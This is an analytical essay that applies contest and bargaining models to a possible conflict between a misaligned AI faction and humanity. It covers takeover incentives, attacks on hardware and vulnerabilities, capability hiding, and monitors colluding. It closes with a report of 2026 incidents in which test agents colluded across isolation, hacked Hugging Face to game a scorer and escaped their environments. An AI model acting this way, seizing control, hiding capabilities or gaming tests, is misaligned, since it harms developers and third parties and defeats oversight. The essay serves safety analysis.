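Two equal sides contest a prize in each of two periods. They arm, and then either fight or settle and split the surplus equally. A war in the first period eliminates the loser, so the winner takes the second prize without arming. The war also destroys part of both prizes.

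Suppose each prize is worth 100, m is 1, war destroys a tenth, and the sides care equally about both periods. A side that settles gets 50 now and another 50 in the second period, when it spends 22.5 on arms, for a total of 77.5. A side that fights has an even chance of winning 90 in each period, worth 90 on average. Both figures leave out first-period arms, which each side has already bought. No division of the first prize can prevent this war, because the two sides together expect 180 from fighting and only 155 from settling.

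In general, both sides prefer war if

φ > (1 + λ) / (1 + λ + λm/2)

where φ is the fraction of the prizes that survives a war and λ is the weight that the sides give to the second period. With m at 1, they fight if war destroys less than 20 per cent when λ is 1, but only if it destroys less than 4 per cent when λ is 0.1. Caring about the future makes war more likely.

Conflict can become more likely as the future matters more. This contradicts a common result about repeated games, in which patient players cooperate because each can punish the other later. Here, victory removes the player who would punish. *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2005) extends the argument to conflicts with no fixed end. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) confirms the effect in a laboratory experiment.

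In the running example, suppose that the common-pool contest lasts two years, that a war in the first year would destroy a tenth of output in both years, and that the winner would control all 100 units in the second year. Under these assumptions, the sides fight. The majority raises its effort from 17.4 to 26.6 units because the prize includes the second year's output. The faction is already using everything it has, so its chance of winning falls from 22 to 16 per cent. Over the two years, the faction expects 24.0 units and the majority 127.6. If both sides had kept to their one-year efforts and settled each year, the faction would have had 34.7 units and the majority 120.6.

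A longer horizon therefore favours the majority on average. But the majority gains only 7 units and accepts a 16 per cent chance of losing everything, so a risk-averse majority would rather settle.

A majority might still attack to avoid spending resources on defence every year. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a state may attack if deterring a rival for ever would take more resources than trying to eliminate it. In the running example, the majority is 34.7 units poorer in every year of armed settlement than it would be if each side kept what it produced.

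### A faction that is expected to grow

Private information is a poor explanation for long wars, because the fighters soon learn how strong their opponents are. Powell points out that 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. He thinks shifts in power are a better explanation. A side that is growing stronger may promise not to exploit its strength, but it will have a reason to break that promise later. Its rival may therefore attack while it still has the advantage.

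Suppose the faction and the majority share an output of 100 a year, and each year counts 10 per cent less than the one before, so all future output is worth 1,000 today. War would destroy a fifth of it. The majority has a 77.6 per cent chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 621 to it.

If the majority waits, the faction can offer it at most this year's entire output of 100. Next year, a faction that bargains as hard as possible will leave the majority only what it could expect from war then. Waiting is therefore worth 100 plus 720 times the majority's chance of winning next year. This is less than 621 if the majority expects that chance to fall below 72.4 per cent. In the common-pool model with m at 1, a war would start if the faction's share of resources grew from 5 to 7.6 per cent within a year.

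The answer changes greatly if the majority can expect better terms next year. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell shows that war is unavoidable under any method of bargaining if the shift in power exceeds everything the sides would save by not fighting. To meet this condition here, the faction's share of resources would have to rise from 5 to about 78 per cent in one year. Powell acknowledges that shifts this large may seem implausible, since a side falling behind can arm more.

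Monteiro, summarising his work with Alexandre Debs in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, attributes most large and rapid shifts in power to military investment rather than economic growth. If rivals could see the investment, they would attack to stop it, so a state that knows this doesn't invest. War therefore requires uncertainty about whether the state is investing.

A faction that was buying chips might be deterred in this way. One that was improving its algorithms would be harder to observe, and a system that grew more capable without choosing to arm would have no decision to reverse in response to a threat. Expected growth therefore favours the majority if it notices the growth in time and can strike effectively. Otherwise, it favours the faction.

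Evidence on preventive war is hard to collect. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that a test requires a measure of the shifts in power that leaders expected, which data on observed power don't provide.

The faction has its own reasons to act early or to wait. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI system that earns a reward of 1 per period, discounts future rewards by 1 per cent per period, and faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown each period. Cooperation is worth about 50 to the system, and seizing control is worth 99 minus any losses it incurs in doing so. Seizing control is therefore the better choice unless those losses exceed about 49.

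But Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it succeeded only 22.4 per cent of the time and failure meant shutdown, it would be worth at most 22, and the system would cooperate. The system would attempt a takeover if its risk of being shut down anyway rose above about 3.6 per cent per period. A majority that often shut systems down on suspicion could therefore provoke the attack it feared.

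### When winnings become next year's resources

In a one-shot model, a side that puts everything into fighting loses nothing by failing to invest, but in a continuing conflict it starts the next year with only what it has won. The table shows the common-pool contest over four years. Each side's income becomes its resources for the next year, and each side looks only one year ahead. Success means a share of output.

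| Year | Incomes at m = 1 (faction / majority) | Incomes at m = 4 (faction / majority) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 / 60.3 | 2.9 / 80.6 |
| 2 | 19.4 / 21.6 | 1.8 / 71.6 |
| 3 | 10.2 / 10.2 | 1.2 / 65.5 |
| 4 | 5.1 / 5.1 | 0.9 / 61.1 |

With m at 1, the weak form of the paradox of power turns into the strong form within three years. The faction catches up with the majority mostly because the majority becomes poorer. By the fourth year, the faction earns about what it would have earned in peace, and the majority has lost 95 per cent of its starting resources. Once the sides are equal, each unit of output would have to become two units of resources to keep them from getting poorer.

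If m is below 3, the faction eventually reaches equality, because its success always exceeds its share of resources. If m is 4, a faction that starts with less than about 31 per cent of resources shrinks towards 0.4 per cent, while one that starts with more still reaches equality. This fits Hirshleifer's argument in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that highly decisive fighting leaves one side in control.

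Survival also depends on each side's viability minimum. At m = 4, a faction that needs 1 unit to keep running fails in the fourth year. At m = 1, a majority that needs 20 units fails in the third year, even though it is as rich as its rival. A majority that must feed billions of people probably has the higher minimum, so a long war of attrition would favour the faction.

These results would change if the sides looked further ahead. A majority that foresaw its decline would fight harder in the first year, as it did in the two-period example. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a similar warning about a dynamic model by Reuveny and Maxwell, whose simulations appear to depend on the parameters chosen.

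A side that gets its wealth by fighting needs others to produce it. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulates 10,000 players who cooperate, exploit cooperators or fight, and who tend to copy richer neighbours. Fights only move wealth between players, and everyone loses a tenth of their holdings each round, so total wealth falls towards zero if no cooperators remain.

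A faction that could keep its own output might therefore do better to build up its resources before fighting. If its 5 units grew by 50 per cent a year and the majority's 95 grew by 10 per cent, it would hold 20 per cent of all resources after five years. Its success in the common-pool contest would then be 45 per cent instead of 22 per cent, if the majority hadn't attacked in the meantime.

### A yearly share or a yearly chance of total victory

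Repetition also makes it matter whether a contest success function gives each side's share of output or its probability of winning. If the faction takes 2 per cent of output each year, the majority keeps 98 per cent indefinitely. If the faction instead has a 2 per cent chance each year of taking control for good, the average loss in the first year is the same, but the cumulative chance of a takeover rises every year.

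| Years | Majority's share of output, if the faction takes 2% a year | Chance that the majority is still in control, if only the faction can win outright | Same chance, if the majority also has a 7% chance of final victory each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 86% |
| 50 | 98% | 36% | 78% |
| 100 | 98% | 13% | 78% |

A side has an advantage if it can end the conflict by winning. A majority that wins every battle but never finds the last hidden copy of the faction can't do this, which is the case in the third column. Its risk of eventually losing grows with each battle even if early results don't change either side's effort, so this effect is different from momentum within a series of battles.

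The majority can limit the danger without a final victory if its defences keep improving. If the faction's yearly chance of success started at 2 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, the total risk would never exceed about 18 per cent.

### Committing first

Most of these models also assume that each side chooses its effort without seeing the other's. In 1987, Avinash Dixit studied what happens when one side can commit its effort first. His question also applies to the earlier fixed-prize contest, where m is 1 and the stakes are 20 for the faction and 80 for the majority.

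| Who commits first | Faction's effort | Majority's effort | Faction's chance of winning | Expected gains (faction / majority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.2 | 12.8 | 20% | 0.8 / 51.2 |
| Majority | 0 | 20 | 0% | 0 / 60 |
| Faction | 1.25 | 8.75 | 12.5% | 1.25 / 61.25 |

If the majority moves first, it commits enough effort to make the faction give up. If the faction moves first, it commits only a little, because a larger effort would provoke a stronger response. The majority can then commit less effort, and both sides do better than when they choose at the same time. The majority gains slightly more by moving second than by moving first, although it would still prefer to move first if it cared mainly about preventing any defeat.

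In the common-pool contest between a faction with 5 units and a majority with 95, the order of moves makes no difference. Whether the faction moves first or second, it commits all 5 units, and the majority's best choice is to commit 17.4.

Striking first differs from committing first because a surprise attack can change the odds of winning. Suppose that 100 units are at stake and war would destroy 20. The faction would win 40 per cent of the time if it struck first, and the majority would win 90 per cent of the time if it struck first. To hold back, the faction would demand at least 32 units and the majority at least 72, which add up to more than 100. Powell stresses that the sides could still find a division that both prefer to war, since any war leaves only 80 units. They fight because neither can guarantee that it won't strike first. The advantage of striking first favours the side that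 can act faster, and AI systems may be able to attack computer networks before people have time to respond.

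## How do the models' quantities apply to AI systems?

The inputs to the contest models are each side's resources, fighting effort and stake, the decisiveness of the fight, and the output that the other side can't take. Soldiers and budgets give at least rough figures for two armies, but several of these quantities are harder to define for AI systems, and some depend on laws and contracts that people could change before any conflict began.

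| Quantity | What it would be for a misaligned faction | What raises it | What lowers it | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power it can use, whoever owns it | Copying itself onto more hardware | Owners switching it off | Chips and electricity, fairly well; skill, poorly |
| Fighting effort | Computing power used to attack or hide instead of for useful work | Computing power that others pay for | Limits and charges on use | Mostly afterwards, from logs |
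| Stake | The gap between victory and defeat | Expecting to be shut down | Storage after defeat, or gains from trade | Only indirectly, from its choices |
| Decisiveness | How much a lead in effort improves the odds | Many independent battles | Flaws that all copies share | Not without records of many fights |
| Secure output | What it would keep without fighting | Property and contract rights | Owners' legal power to take or delete it | Partly, from the law and its enforcement |

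### Resources without ownership

In the running example, the faction has 5 units of computing power, but AI systems today own no hardware. They run in companies' data centres, and the companies can legally switch them off. The faction has its 5 units only until the owners notice and respond. If the owners cut off 4 units before the fight, the faction's success in the common-pool contest with m = 1 would fall from 22 to 10 per cent.

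Copying can add to the faction's resources, but only if the copies reach new hardware. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, note that running more copies of a program often costs little. (This is Ben Garfinkel, not the Michelle Garfinkel who wrote with Skaperdas.) A hundred copies that share 5 units of computing power still have only 5 units between them. If the copies took over 5 of the majority's units, the faction would have 10 against 90, and its success would rise to 32 per cent.

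Captured hardware also needs people to repair it and keep it powered. If a fifth of the faction's hardware failed each year and nobody replaced it, 5 units would shrink to 1.6 in five years.

It is easier to count an AI system's chips than to measure what it can do with them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Such errors can change the model's result a lot. If each of the faction's 5 units were as effective as four of the majority's, its success would be 42 per cent instead of 22.

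### Who pays for the effort

When an agent uses its developer's hardware for an attack, the developer loses the useful work that hardware would have done, and the agent may give up nothing of its own. The agent would then have little reason to limit the computing power it puts into the attack, even if the prize is small. The same would be true of an agent whose training never penalised its use of computing power.

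Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three ways to measure investment in a conflict: the resources committed, the capabilities they provide, and the utility a side loses by committing them. This loss often matters most for strategy but is hard to measure. Logs might record how much computing power a faction used in an attack, but not what else the faction would have wanted to do with it.

### Shutdown, property and trade

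The legal power to switch off an AI system raises the system's stake in a conflict and leaves it with no secure output. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this power would put humans and human-level AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

In this argument, an owner has a reason to switch off or reprogram even a partly misaligned system, because a system whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The system has a reason to resist, since either action would stop it from pursuing its goals. Its resistance gives the owner and the government more reason to act against it.

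Threatening to punish the system would add little, because it already expects to be shut down. Humans could grant it a right not to be shut down, but they can't credibly promise to respect that right as AI systems improve, because it benefits the AI at the humans' expense.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. A contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as computing power for a new medicine. If these exchanges continued long enough, both sides would gain more from them than from victory.

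In the earlier example with complementary outputs, the faction could have had 26.8 units in peace and only 18.6 in war, but nothing guaranteed that it would get the 26.8. Enforceable contracts could help provide that guarantee.

The gains from trade needed to make peace the better choice for the faction depend on what it would get by winning. Suppose it could produce 5 units a year by itself and has a 10 per cent chance of winning permanent control of 100 units a year. Fighting is then worth 10 units a year on average, so trade would have to add more than 5 units a year. If war would end the human work that produces half of the 100 units, fighting would be worth only 5 units a year, and any gain from trade would be enough.

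The proposal is therefore weakest when the winner could keep everything running without the loser. In that case, as in the earlier two-period model, caring about the future can make war more attractive. Property rights would also let the faction accumulate resources, which reduces its motive to fight now but increases its ability to fight later. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not remove the risk, and they see the rights as a basis for imposing legal duties on AI systems.

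### When more investment helps the attacker

Garfinkel and Dafoe use contest success functions to ask how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more. In their model of cyberattacks, a system has N undiscovered vulnerabilities. The attacker finds A of them, while the defender finds and fixes D. If the two search independently, the expected number that only the attacker has found is

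A × (N − D) / N

The table applies this formula to a system with 100 vulnerabilities and a majority that finds four times as many as the faction.

| Faction finds | Majority finds and fixes | Expected number that only the faction has |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 48 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 80 | 4.0 |
| 25 | 100 | 0 |

When both sides have found few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching gives the faction more ways in. Later, the majority has fixed so many flaws that few are left. Neither the ratio form nor the difference form produces this rise and fall.

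The defender eventually wins in this model because it can cover every point of attack, and covering a point stops attacks there. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a larger army leaves fewer gaps along a border. They doubt that it holds for missile defence, because if a defender launched enough missiles to block every path, the missiles would interfere with one another.

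An average can also understate the danger if the faction needs only one way in. If the majority has fixed 80 of the 100 vulnerabilities and the faction has found 20, the faction has about a 99 per cent chance of knowing at least one that the majority missed. If the majority has fixed 95 and the faction has found 24, the chance is still 75 per cent. More investment on both sides therefore lowers the danger only slightly until the majority's search is almost complete.

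Better AI tools won't necessarily take the majority that far. In the model, no new vulnerabilities appear, but in practice new software can introduce them faster than defenders remove them. Some weaknesses also can't be fixed, such as an employee whom an attacker might deceive. The majority can only watch these, and its attention is limited. But if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender.

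These effects concern how well attack and defence work, so in the ratio form they would change the weight on each side's effort rather than m. Estimating m would take a record of many conflicts between AI systems, and no such record exists.

### Could the majority copy the faction?

If the majority's AI systems are as capable as the faction's, they might be able to use the same strategies. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines the idea that an aligned majority can copy any strategy a misaligned AI uses and so keep its share of influence over the future.

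The argument relies on symmetry. Suppose the majority divides its 95 units among nineteen groups of 5, and each group does what the faction does. All twenty groups then have the same prospects, so the faction can expect one twentieth of the total influence. This holds for any level of decisiveness, as long as the contest treats all groups alike.

In the common-pool model, by contrast, a faction with 5 per cent of resources wins 22 per cent of output. The majority could copy the faction there too by putting everything into fighting, but then nobody would produce anything. Copying makes more sense when the prize is long-run influence rather than this year's income. In the earlier contest over a prize worth 2,000 units, both sides committed everything and the faction's success was 5 per cent.

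The assumption fails if the majority can't or won't do what the faction does. People want to use some of their resources now. If they put only 30 of their 95 units towards long-run influence and the faction puts in all 5, the faction's share rises to 14 per cent. Christiano describes this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic argument.

Aligned systems may also achieve less with the same resources. If each of the majority's units were only 80 per cent as effective as the faction's, the faction's share would be 6 per cent, so this handicap alone would make little difference. If people insisted on understanding every strategy before approving it, the effect would be much larger, because the faction could use strategies the majority's systems were not allowed to try. People might also hand resources to a misaligned system that seemed helpful. Humans also need time to make decisions,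 and because they need food and air, they can't copy a strategy that makes the planet uninhabitable.

The groups must also be willing to act, and Park and Tegmark's complacent or defeatist members might not be. Also, nobody can copy a strategy that the faction keeps hidden.

### When AI no longer needs people

Trade and control over hardware both give people leverage over AI systems. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses a bargaining model to examine whether a peaceful agreement would leave humans better off than they were before AI as that leverage shrinks.

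Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people. Let x be the share of resources that people need to be as well off as before AI, and γ the cost they could impose on the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output. An AI that cares nothing for people will accept an agreement that leaves them better off than before only if

x < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive when people use them, so people need only a fifth of them to be as well off as before. If the AI could produce 70 per cent of its output alone, it would give up as much as 30 per cent of resources in return for human cooperation, which is more than people need. If it could produce 90 per cent alone, it would give up only 10 per cent, unless people could also make it lose more than another 10 per cent of its output.

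The AI's capability matters here only through γ. If people can destroy a fixed amount of the AI's output, that amount becomes a smaller fraction as the AI produces more. A legal right to switch a system off counts towards γ only while somebody can enforce it. Contest models calculate what each side could expect from a fight, so they could help to estimate γ, which Mohseni treats as given.

Even when the condition holds, an AI with enough bargaining power may leave people with less than they had before. The AI's dependence on data centres gives leverage only to owners it can't replace. If it could rent the same computing power from several competing companies, they would bid the price down until none of them gained from the deal. A single company that controlled all the hardware could do well, but everyone else would depend on how that company treated them.

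Once people have no leverage left, they stay better off than before only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni measures this care as the weight the AI gives to human welfare rather than to its own goal. If people again need a fifth of resources, the weight must be at least 24 per cent when the AI produces 1 unit of its goal from all resources, and at least 97 per cent when it produces 100 units. These figures depend on the units of measurement, and the required weight keeps rising only if the AI's goal can always use more resources.

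AI systems that care about people could also lose out to those that don't, because they leave people resources that a misaligned system would keep. Suppose aligned systems leave people 20 per cent of resources, while monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and remove 80 per cent of what those systems have. Misaligned systems then lose 40 per cent on average, more than aligned systems give up, so the misaligned systems die out. But if the monitors are drawn from the AI population, misaligned systems take over once they make up more than half of it.

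Mohseni's results challenge Salib and Goldstein's proposal, since rights to trade matter less to an AI that gains nothing from trading. Salib and Goldstein exclude systems so capable that they need nothing from humans. Mohseni only assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable, so it is unclear how soon such systems could exist. An AI that no longer needed people might leave them alone if it didn't want their land, energy or materials.

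AI systems' dependence on people may be easier to measure than their capability. Researchers could track how much of the labour, chips and electricity that AI systems use still requires people. Capability tests are less reliable because even an aligned system might hide its abilities if it expected people to halt it for being too capable.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally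 impossible.

The agents that hacked Hugging Face wanted a passing score, not control of resources, and they used OpenAI's computing power rather than their own. OpenAI wasn't choosing its effort in response, since it didn't learn of the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The attack was therefore not a contest for power, and it provides no estimate of m or of a faction's chance of defeating a majority that fights back.

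It does support the idea that agents may make a large effort for a small prize when the effort uses somebody else's resources. It is also relevant to free-riding, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But these agents shared an unusually clear common aim, so they may not show how AI systems would behave if they had to divide a prize. They also made part of their effort because they believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check.

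Measuring the agents' effort was difficult even afterwards. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and had about 1,300 transcripts. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A majority trying to measure a faction's effort during a conflict would probably have much less access.

OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This resembles fighting effort because it took computing power and people away from other work, but it is closer to protecting against attack than to building a force to fight with. It also doesn't show what fraction of their resources the companies committed, because computers that stop training one model could do other work, and more reliable products are also worth more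 to customers.

The responses show that a majority can bear large costs even when the agents gain almost nothing. More spending on security may not prevent another attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to solve the problem. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The main caution in applying the contest models is that agents may be able to reach more computing power than their developer assigns them.
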